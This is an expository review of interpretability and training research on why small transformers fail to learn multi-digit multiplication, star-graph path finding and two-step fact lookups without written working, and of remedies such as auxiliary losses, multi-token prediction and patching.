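Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two copies of a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. Each had two layers with four attention heads, and trained on the same 80,800 problems, with every number written lowest digit first. One copy trained only on questions and answers. The other began with written working, which for 12 × 34 would look like this in ordinary digit order:

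12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408

The working gives the partial products, 48 and 360, and their running total. After each pass through the data, the team removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. This method is called implicit chain of thought.

The model trained this way solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps. The direct model got about 1% right and did no better on the problems it had trained on. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 didn't improve this, and neither did using a 12-layer model.

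The direct model quickly learned the units digit, the tens digit and the highest digit, which depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers, and later learned the hundreds digit. It never fully learned the four digits in between, from the thousands to the millions. But it got about 81% of individual digits right, which is about 1.5 wrong digits per answer. Guessing the four middle digits at random would get 3.6 of them wrong on average, so the model had evidently learned something about them.

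### Looking for the running sum

Bai and colleagues replaced one digit of the question at a time and measured how the logits for each digit of the answer changed. In the model trained with disappearing steps, the middle digits of the answer depended on the digits they should. In the direct model, some of these dependencies were missing.

They then trained linear probes to predict the running sum for each digit from the hundreds to the millions. The probes read the last layer after its attention heads but before its MLP. Their average error was much lower on the successful model than on the direct model. The direct model is a useful control because its hidden states came from the same kind of questions. If a linear probe could compute the running sum from the digits alone, it should have done about as well on both models.

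The direct model therefore resembles the toy model's undetected regime. A linear probe could have missed a running sum stored in a curved form, but the model's insensitivity to relevant digits also suggests that it never computed the sum accurately. If so, adjusting the readout couldn't have fixed the answers.

### Storing and retrieving partial products

The attention patterns suggest how the successful model computes the running sum with only two layers. At each position, a first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about that pair in the hidden state. When the model later writes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs it needs.

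Call the digits of the two numbers a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, starting from the units. The hundreds digit needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry that depends on a₁b₀, a₀b₁ and a₀b₀. The model stores most of these pairs at three positions:

| Position in the text | Pairs stored there by the first layer |
|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ |
| Units digit of the answer | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ |

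The second layer reads from all three. Bai and colleagues are less sure where the model gets a₀b₀, which has little effect on the hundreds digit.

They describe the first layer as caching partial products, but each head's output is only a weighted sum of two vectors, one per digit. That sum identifies the two digits without multiplying them, so a later step, perhaps the layer's MLP, has to compute the product. They didn't overwrite the stored states to see whether the answer changed, so the patterns show where the model could get each product but are weaker evidence that it uses every stored pair this way.

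### Adding the running sum to the loss

If the direct model fails because it doesn't learn the running sum, training it to predict that sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and added its error to the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

Here λ sets the weight of the added term. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards. Its attention formed a similar pattern of storage and retrieval, although one head also attended to all the relevant digits at once.

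The successful models had the same architecture as the one that failed, so the architecture can represent a solution that direct training didn't find. The UChicago Data Science Institute's plain-language account of the research, *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, is therefore wrong to attribute the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results.

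The model's wrong answers kept the next-token loss on the middle digits high, even though other weights would have made it much lower. In the biography experiments, by contrast, a model could reduce its loss almost to zero without linking a name to an employer. Bai and colleagues conclude that training settled in a local optimum, where small changes to the weights don't reduce the loss. The added loss made the solution easier to reach by supplying the correct running sum for every digit. Because it taught the model to compute this sum, its success isn't evidence that the direct model had already been computing it.

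### Next-token training can succeed

Bai and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that gradient descent on the next-token loss doesn't encourage transformers to learn the right long-range dependencies. Other experiments suggest that this depends on the data and the format. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained models to multiply five-digit numbers with ordinary next-token training and no written steps:

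| Changes to the model or its training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None (one layer) | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, answers written lowest digit first | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy problems | 64.9% |
| All three changes | 99.9% |

In the easy problems, the second number had only one nonzero digit, so the model could learn to multiply by a single digit before it had to combine several partial products. Bai and colleagues' models already wrote the lowest digit first, and extra layers alone didn't help them, so a larger share of easy problems might have provided some of the benefit of the added loss.

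Putting spaces between digits can affect how well a model learns to multiply. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer models on a million four-digit multiplications, chosen so that problems with many carries were common. Three models trained with a space between digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of the answers right, while the one model trained without spaces got 1%. They suggest that a space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. But the spaces also add positions for computation and may make the digits easier to align, and they haven't yet tested these explanations separately.

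Activation patching showed that the best model used the carry. The team paired problems whose digit products for the thousands place had the same or nearly the same total, but whose carries into that place differed, with 10 in one problem and 5 in the other. They copied the hidden state at the space before the thousands digit from one problem into the other. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. The copied state may have contained the running sum rather than the carry alone, because the matched problems don't distinguish between the two. Either way, the patching provides causal evidence, which Bai and colleagues' probes couldn't.

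The carry's value corresponded to an angle on a ring, which a linear probe for a single number might read poorly. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly in the two middle digits, and the wrong digits were nearly always off by one. The carry may have been off by one, or the model may have had the right carry and made a small error converting it to a digit. Patching or probing the model on the problems it got wrong could help show which.

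### Partly right answers from pretrained models

Models trained on ordinary text also give wrong answers that contain part of the right one. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small pretrained models 16,991 multiplication problems and made them answer immediately. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, and problems with more carries were generally harder. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer differed from the right one by 1.1% on average.

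When Qwen's tens digit was wrong, it was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A partial rule could produce this pattern. For example, 48 × 73 is a multiple of 4 because 48 is, and it ends in 4 because 8 × 3 does. A multiple of 4 that ends in 4 must have an even tens digit, and a model could learn this without computing the carry. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Bolton and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, so they can't say whether Qwen used such a rule or had computed the correct digit and then lost it.

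### Is the difficulty in the task or the layout?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication involves long-range dependencies only because researchers write the problem as a single line of text and have a transformer process it in a fixed number of layers. When people multiply on paper, each step uses only a few nearby digits.

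Wei arranges the digit products in a grid instead, using binary numbers. For example, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11 in binary, so all four digit products are 1:

| | b₀ = 1 | b₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding along the diagonals gives 1 for the lowest place, 2 for the next and 1 for the one after. In binary, a 2 becomes a 0 and carries 1 to the next place, so the second place carries 1 to the third, which becomes 2 and also carries 1. The result is 1001, or 9. In Wei's version, values move diagonally one cell at a time into the first column, where carries pass from each cell to the next. No step needs information from beyond the neighbouring cells.

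A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Five alternatives, including transformers and Mamba (an architecture that reads its input in sequence), also learned to predict single steps perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when Wei applied them repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training.

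These results show that a local method can work, but the network had a lot of help. The grid already contains every digit product, so the network doesn't have to find and multiply the right pairs, which is much of what Bai and colleagues' model has to learn. Training also supplied the correct next state of the whole grid at each step, which is more guidance than the added loss gave. The transformers failed on the same grid, so the layout alone wasn't enough. Wei thinks the layout and the architecture have to suit each other.

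The dispute is partly about what counts as a long-range dependency. Wei doesn't include information that travels from cell to cell over many steps. A two-layer transformer that must write the thousands digit immediately can't spread the work over many steps, so it has to gather information from distant positions. Bai and colleagues are right about that model, although the same product can be computed another way, as Wei points out. Satariyan and colleagues' use of spaces is better evidence that layout affects learning in an ordinary transformer, because the digits and their order stayed the same.

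### When the model can write out its working

Both accounts imply that writing out the working should help. In Bai and colleagues' account, the direct model is not trained on intermediate values. When the text includes the partial products and totals, the next-token loss trains the model to predict them too. In Wei's account, each written token gives the model another step of computation, but the text is still a single line, so the improvement may be limited.

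When the numbers have a fixed length, written working can raise accuracy to 100% or close to it. Satariyan and colleagues' model reached 100% when it was trained with written working. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a one-layer transformer that couldn't multiply two five-digit numbers directly. It reached 80.2% when it wrote a product for each digit of the second number before the final answer, and 99.6% when it also wrote results lowest digit first. This order helps because the model can use the lower digits it has already written when it does the final addition.

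The best commercial models can now multiply much longer numbers. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 6 of 100 products of four-digit numbers right. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) describes an informal test of seven products of numbers with up to nine digits, each asked five times. In the test's June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but the original test compared answers with a rounded product, so it may have marked correct answers wrong. Some earlier models broke the problem into easier parts. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766. The test doesn't compare answers with and without such working, so it doesn't show how much of the multiplication the newer models can do without it.

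## Finding a path through a graph

In path finding, teacher forcing reveals so much about the next step that a model can fail to learn the task, whereas in multiplication it reveals little about the next digit. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a path-finding puzzle that has an easy solution, but models trained with ordinary next-token prediction do no better on it than guessing.

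### A star with several arms

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between them, called edges. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length leave a start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. A small example has two arms:

7 → 12 → 3 → 25

7 → 40 → 9 → 31

The model receives the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write the path from start to goal. If the goal is 31, the right answer is 7, 40, 9, 31. Every puzzle has new random labels, so the model can't memorize that 40 leads to 31.

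Only the first step involves a choice. It is easiest to choose by working backwards, because only one edge leads into each node. Node 9 comes before 31, and 40 comes before 9. But the model has to do all of this before it writes 40.

For this puzzle, the loss has three terms:

−log p(40 | puzzle, 7) − log p(9 | puzzle, 7, 40) − log p(31 | puzzle, 7, 40, 9)

With teacher forcing, the model's input includes the true 40 when it predicts 9, so it can find the edge that starts at 40 and copy the other end. It can predict 31 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to its trainer's involuntary cues. Early in training, models learn to copy in this way. The last two terms then fall almost to zero and no longer help the model learn to trace the path backwards.

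The first term alone gives little guidance. Suppose tracing the path takes four steps and the model could perform any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a combination with three right steps does no better than one with none, so the loss doesn't fall as the model gets closer to the right combination. They accept that the argument fails if the model can learn one operation and reuse it at every step.

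Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) give a more formal reason in *The Belief State Transformer*. They prove that once a model copies perfectly, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning parity. Their proof turns the string into a graph with two arms, which swap sides at every 1 and run straight at every 0. An arm ends on the side where it began only if the number of swaps is even, so the right first step reveals the parity.

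### Accuracy at the level of guessing

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019 that had already learned from ordinary text. The node counts are for one arm and include the start:

| | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
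|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an arm | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary training | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Training on the first step alone | 50.2% | 50.4% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Training on reversed paths | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Training without the true prefix | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

A small transformer and a Mamba model, both trained from scratch in the ordinary way, did no better than guessing, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

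To check that the models were copying, the researchers gave them a random first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm containing that step to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the right first step, the small transformer completed even 40-node paths with few errors. The failure therefore doesn't come from small mistakes building up as the model writes, a common criticism of next-token prediction.

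Training on the first step alone prevents copying, but it didn't help. The model needs information from the later steps to learn the first one, and copying lets it predict those steps without using that information.

Reversing the path puts the goal first, so each new node takes a single lookup. This shows that the models can follow edges backwards when they write down each step. Training without the true prefix better tests whether a model can trace the path internally. It replaces the earlier nodes of the path with a dummy token, so the model has to predict every node from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 Large learned to do this for three of the five shapes. On five-arm graphs, it learned the later nodes first, as it would if it were working backwards from the goal. It couldn't fit even the training data for the other two shapes. The small transformer solved only the simplest shape this way, and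 Mamba solved none.

### A failure to reach the optimum

Solving the puzzle minimises the expected next-token loss. The right path is the only possible continuation, so a perfect next-token predictor would give it a probability of 1. On new graphs with five arms, a model that guesses the first step and copies the rest has an average loss of log 5, or about 1.61, per path, while a model that finds the right arm has a loss of 0. Training nevertheless doesn't find the weights that minimise the expected loss.

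The original experiments don't show this clearly, because most of the models fitted their training graphs perfectly and so had low training loss. They had apparently memorised the right first steps. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) ruled out memorisation by generating new graphs throughout training. After 100 million examples, small transformers still failed on graphs with only nine nodes. Models that fail in this way give each arm the same probability, so their training loss stays well above the minimum.

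Probes suggest that the failing models haven't computed the path. Hu and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict each node of the path from a single hidden state, using graphs with two arms of five nodes. The probes couldn't recover the whole path from a model with ordinary training, but they could from the new kind of model that Hu and colleagues designed. Nonlinear probes can do some of the computing themselves, so their failure is more informative than a linear probe's would be. This result matches the undetected regime in the toy model.

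### Easier versions of the same problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that teacher forcing causes similar failures in other tasks that require looking ahead, such as planning the plot of a story, but they didn't test this. Frydenlund argues that the conjecture is unfounded, or at least very limited, because with small changes, ordinary transformers can learn the puzzle using teacher forcing.

One change hides some of the true path during training or replaces it with random nodes, which makes copying less reliable. Two others leave copying just as easy but add easier versions of the problem, either by including arms of different lengths or by sometimes placing the goal partway along an arm. A goal one edge from the start takes one lookup, a goal two edges away takes two, and the model can build up from there. Easy problems helped models learn multiplication in much the same way. Copying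 therefore isn't enough to explain the failure, since models can learn both to copy and to choose the right arm.

Hu and colleagues had also tried nearer goals and failed. When Frydenlund repeated the test in the original setting, with a fixed set of training graphs, more possible labels, and the question placed after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a method can't work.

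The order of the edges also matters. Ordinary training succeeded on some graphs when each arm's edges appeared in order from start to end, even with edges from other arms in between. This kind of transformer can pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a random order makes the edges harder to connect.

In one variant, Frydenlund also had models list each arm's first node together with its last node before writing the path. The models learned to list the first nodes in the right order, but usually couldn't match them to the right last nodes. Since matching them involves no choice between arms, this failure suggests that the hard part is following several edges internally rather than planning.

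None of Frydenlund's methods worked well as the arms became longer or more numerous, and the largest graphs had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm. So Bachmann and Nagarajan are right that ordinary training can fail on a task that the same model could learn if trained differently. But the failure depends heavily on the training examples, and it is poor evidence that next-token training can't teach planning in general.

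### Predicting more than one token

Another remedy is multi-token prediction, which adds outputs that predict tokens further ahead during training. The model still writes one token at a time afterwards. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two arms of five nodes.

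They explain this with a simplified two-layer model and a graph whose arms have three nodes. At the start node, the extra output has to predict the goal, which trains the first layer to attend to the goal in the prompt. The second layer then only has to find the node before the goal. A standard eight-layer model showed a similar attention pattern on graphs with five arms of five nodes. Like the added loss that made multiplication learnable, the extra prediction trains the model on an intermediate result.

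Multi-token prediction helps even when the model can't find the next node by copying. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. On logic puzzles where the model had to make each variable true or false to satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy was 10.4% with ordinary training, 28.2% with one extra token and 87.5% with six. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, multi-token prediction raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

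Some large models already train this way. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned to predict the next two tokens, so results from pure next-token training may not apply to every current model.

Hu and colleagues' Belief State Transformer reads the beginning of a text forwards and the end backwards, and learns to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. When it writes, it receives no ending, so it has no more information about the path than an ordinary model. It solved all three graph shapes they tried, including one with arms of 20 nodes, while predicting the whole path at once worked only on the smallest. Removing either the backward reader or the backward prediction reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

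Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in a flexible order, can also avoid the problem. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for three such models on graphs with five arms, where an ordinary model did no better than guessing.

Ordinary prediction can also be enough if the text includes the search. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen written searches and then apply it to new graphs. Depth-first search follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to try another. Because the text includes the dead ends, the model never has to predict in advance which branch leads to the goal.

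### Does good prediction require a summary of the past?

The star graph raises a more general question about how much a next-token predictor has to work out in advance. Two lines of theory seem to give opposite answers.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, argue that good prediction requires keeping track of the hidden process that generates the text. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading in the middle has to infer the current position in the pattern:

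| Last two symbols | What comes next in the pattern | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | R | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The two cases lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the symbol after it. A network that carries forward only a fixed summary of the past has to distinguish them, or it will predict badly one step later. The reader's belief state consists of the probabilities of being at each position.

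Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes, with three and five hidden states, until their predictions were close to optimal. A linear probe recovered the belief states for both. For the first process, the probe needed only the last layer. For the second, where different belief states often lead to the same next-token prediction, the probe worked on all the layers together but not on any single layer. The team didn't test whether the models used the belief states.

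Hu and colleagues prove that even a perfect next-token predictor can lack such a summary in its final hidden state. Suppose the only texts are ACA and BCB, each equally likely. The second letter is always C, so the final hidden state after the first letter can be the same for A and B. When the model later predicts the third letter, it can look back at the first.

Multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee a summary either. Suppose the texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The next two letters match after D and differ after S. But in both cases each letter on its own is equally likely to be A or B, so a model that predicts the two letters separately can treat D and S alike. The Belief State Transformer can't, because it also has to predict the second letter given the third. Hu and colleagues prove that if its predictions are perfect, its forward state contains everything needed to generate the rest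 of the text correctly.

The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues' counterexample is about the final hidden state, while Shai and colleagues look across all layers. In the ACA example, the input vector for the first letter still distinguishes A from B. The theorem behind Shai and colleagues' argument applies to networks with a fixed summary, and they present the extension to transformers as a hypothesis.

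A transformer can predict perfectly without representing, at each position, everything it will need for later predictions. If the texts were ACCA and BCCB, it could leave the first letter out of every layer at the first C, then use attention to retrieve that letter at the second C, when it has to predict the last letter. Shai and colleagues' experiments are evidence about what training tends to produce in small models, not about what every good predictor must contain.

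Neither result conflicts with the failure on star graphs. Shai and colleagues assume nearly optimal prediction, which the failing models never reach. A perfect predictor would need the right first step in its final hidden state before writing it, but it could compute the later steps only when they were needed.

### Graphs stored in the weights

Models do much better when they memorise one large graph than when they read a new one in each prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers and Mamba models on the individual edges of a single star graph with up to 50,000 nodes, and on the paths to some of its goals. They then tested the models on the other goals, whose paths the models had seen only as separate edges.

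The models often found the right arm, in some cases with 100% accuracy. They succeeded even when the path examples trained them only on the first step. GPT-2 Large had learned nothing from that training when the graph was in the prompt. These paths were up to ten steps long.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by how the models store the graph. The vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm became more similar to each other than to those of other arms. The model can therefore find the right arm in one comparison, by choosing the arm whose first node has the vector most similar to the goal's. If the model instead stored each edge as a separate entry in a table, finding the first step would take one lookup after another, and the loss would give little guidance.

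This arrangement also appeared in models trained only on single edges. After further training on the first step alone, these models reached high accuracy on paths they hadn't seen. When the researchers froze the node vectors so that training couldn't rearrange them, models failed to learn the task. This supports their explanation, although they can't say why training produces this arrangement when a table of edges would fit the data equally well.

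The result weakens the claim that the first step alone gives too little signal. Whether that signal is enough depends on what the model has already computed. Training can bring the nodes of each arm of a memorised graph together over many weight updates, but when the graph is in the prompt, the model has to join the edges while it processes the text, with new labels each time. Success on the memorised graph is therefore no evidence that the model can search a new one.

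On large memorised graphs, training had to include each edge in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. The experiments used artificial symbols and mostly star-shaped graphs. Facts in ordinary text are less regular, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that attempts to have language models combine such facts without written steps have had mixed results.

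## Multi-step problems answered without written working

To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must retrieve two facts: that John Lennon performed the song and that Lennon was married to Yoko Ono. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups in one pass through its layers. Models often fail these questions even when they answer both of the single-step questions correctly. In those cases the weights contain both facts, so the failure must come from combining them.

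### Two lookups in one pass

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. If a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it may be able to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without identifying John Lennon. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, instead leave out questions whose starting name and answer may have appeared together in the training text.

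Biran and colleagues tested what a hidden state encodes by copying it into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". The copied state replaces the last name on the list. If the model continues with "John Lennon", the state counts as encoding him. This method, called Patchscopes, needs no trained probe. But each state had many chances to produce a match, because the team inserted it at every layer in turn and sampled three continuations each time.

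When models answered correctly, the intermediate answer (Lennon) was decodable at the end of the song title in 46% to 75% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer was decodable at the last word of the question in 71% to 86% of cases, usually in later layers. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first became decodable at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5.

This order suggests why models fail. Each layer has its own weights and processes each position only once. If the fact about Lennon's wife is stored in layer 6, the model can't use it when Lennon's name emerges at layer 12. Consistent with this, the intermediate name appeared later in Llama 3 8B when the answer was wrong, at layer 11.9 on average. But only four of the six models showed such a delay, and in one of those it was just 0.2 layers.

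### Copying a later state back to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation with a method they call back-patching, which lets the model attempt the lookup again. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. On questions where a model could recall both facts but failed to combine them, back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position.

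However, an error counted as repaired if any choice of the two layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such choices. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer for some unrelated reason, back-patching would appear to repair 39% of errors. The main results don't include a comparison with random vectors or with states from other questions. Every originally correct answer stayed correct, but this required only one harmless choice of layers per question.

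The layers where back-patching worked are better evidence. At the last word, it succeeded most often when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. Biran and colleagues accept that back-patching isn't a practical remedy, since nobody yet knows how to choose the layers in advance.

Even a genuine repair doesn't show that the original hidden state contained "Yoko Ono". That state may have contained only Lennon and the request for a spouse, which the earlier layers then used to find the answer. The same objection applies to the team's finding that Patchscopes recovered the right final answer from the last word in 33% to 65% of the questions that models got wrong. Inserting a state into an early layer of the second prompt gives the model extra layers of computation, so it may have completed the lookup there.

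### Facts that the upper layers never learned

A later experiment more strongly supports the idea that the second lookup happens in the wrong layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. In training, every fact appeared on its own, but 5% were never used in a two-step question.

The model learned to answer new two-step questions if their second fact had appeared in two-step training examples, even if the first fact had not. When the second fact had appeared only on its own in training, accuracy stayed near chance.

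The first lookup succeeded. By layer 5, the logit lens gave the middle item a high probability. As training went on, the model increasingly still gave the right answer when researchers replaced its hidden state for this item with one for the same item from a different fact. So the model had learned to represent the item in much the same way whichever fact it came from.

The problem was in the upper layers. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it to the output, so training on single facts does not push the upper layers to store them. The model could look up a fact from text but not from its own intermediate result, much as a model in the biography experiments could recall an employer from one piece of text but not from another.

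Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model could use every stored fact twice. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose to 97% when only the second fact was missing from two-step training, and to 84% when both were. On questions made from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. This design builds back-patching into the model with the layers fixed in advance, so these figures don't depend on searching for a successful patch.

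Storage in the wrong layers can't be the only difficulty, though, because models also struggle when the prompt states the facts. Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series, from November 2026, used prompts with three birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else. The model had to combine two of the sentences to find a person's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

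### Longer chains of facts

When a question takes more than two steps, the model may not do the lookups in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was first decodable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, while the answer to the first step was not decodable at the subject until layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-step questions.

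Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many things related to the question at once, including likely final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The early signal could also be a guess, since the wording of a long question can suggest an answer. They required the model to answer each single-fact question correctly too, but this doesn't rule out a guess. In GPT-J, corrupting early states near the end of the question lowered the right answer's probability more than corrupting the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, corrupting the subject lowered it more.

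When models contained every fact needed for a question but still answered it wrong, the facts needed for later steps were harder to decode from early layers, and the right answer often did not stand out in late layers. This pattern looks more like a weak signal for the right answer than a finished answer that the last layers discard.

### Copying states from a written solution

Models do much better on arithmetic problems when they write out the steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested whether a single hidden state from a written solution contains enough information to solve the problem. The tests used 1,319 grade-school word problems and two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

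The researchers first had the models solve each problem step by step and saved the hidden states. They then gave the models the same problem with an instruction to state only the final number. In this second run, they replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the state from one token of the written solution, at the same layer. The model then continued freely for up to 400 tokens. The researchers repeated this for every token of the solution at about half of the layers.

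| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with written steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Right when told to answer at once | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems where at least one patch gave the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's written solutions were wrong for 211 problems, but at least one patch led to the right answer for all but six of them. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that hidden states can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the written solution is wrong.

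### One success among thousands of patches

A written solution of 150 tokens gives 2,400 patches in Llama, because the researchers used 16 layers. If each patch has an independent chance p of producing the right answer, the chance that at least one of n patches does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The 99.5% figure would be about as high even if patches worked far less often. If the 2,400 patches tried for each problem were independent, a success rate of only 0.2% would be enough to recover 99.2% of problems. Real patches aren't independent, but they clearly have an effect, since about a quarter of Llama's succeeded, while it got only 8.7% of problems right without patching.

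Picking out the successful patch also requires knowing the right answer. Choosing one patch from 2,400 can supply about 11 bits of information, enough to identify one number among 2,400. A model would have the answer in a more useful sense if a single patch, chosen using one set of problems, also worked on new ones, or if the most common answer across all the patches was usually right.

Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the copied state matters. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. The right answer still appeared 20.7% of the time. This rose to 67.0% when the replacement was partly aligned with the original state (a cosine similarity of 0.5), so the direction of the state matters a great deal.

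But this control doesn't test the 99.5% figure. A random success rate of 20.7% averages about 135 successes per problem. Those successes may have come mostly from a few easy problems, but the paper doesn't report how many problems random vectors solved at least once. The researchers also tried random vectors only where real patches had worked. That is a reasonable way to study those patches, but a fair comparison for "at least one success" would also try random vectors everywhere else.

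How could a random vector lead to the right answer? The problem is still in the prompt, and the patch may simply disrupt the instruction to answer at once. The model can then write out the steps and solve the problem afresh. Llama's success after patching depended heavily on what it wrote:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Right answers |
|---|---|
| A full written solution | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
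| One short step | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

When Llama still gave only a final answer after a patch, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more than without one. At least one of these answers was right for 92.7% of problems, but they made up about two fifths of the output, so each problem had hundreds of attempts. Some of the copied states also came from the end of the written solution, where the answer appears.

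In one of the repaired problems, a plane travels 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the question asks how many more hours it needs to travel another 2,000 miles. The original solution correctly calculated 5 hours, then wrongly subtracted the first 3. After a patch, the model made a second attempt in which it wrote out the speed, 400 miles per hour, divided 2,000 by 400 and stopped at 5. This result doesn't require the copied state to have contained the number 5.

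The best places to copy from also fit this explanation. When the model had enough room to write, the best single combination of token position and layer in the first quarter of the solution solved up to 80% of problems. No combination from the later quarters solved more than 24%. Searching thousands of patches can't explain the 80%, because it came from one fixed combination. But the model has done little of the arithmetic that early in a solution, so the copied state may act mainly as an instruction to work step by step, much as Nadaf's steering vectors seemed to. If so, accuracy should approach the 84.6% that Llama reached with written steps, and 80% is close to that.

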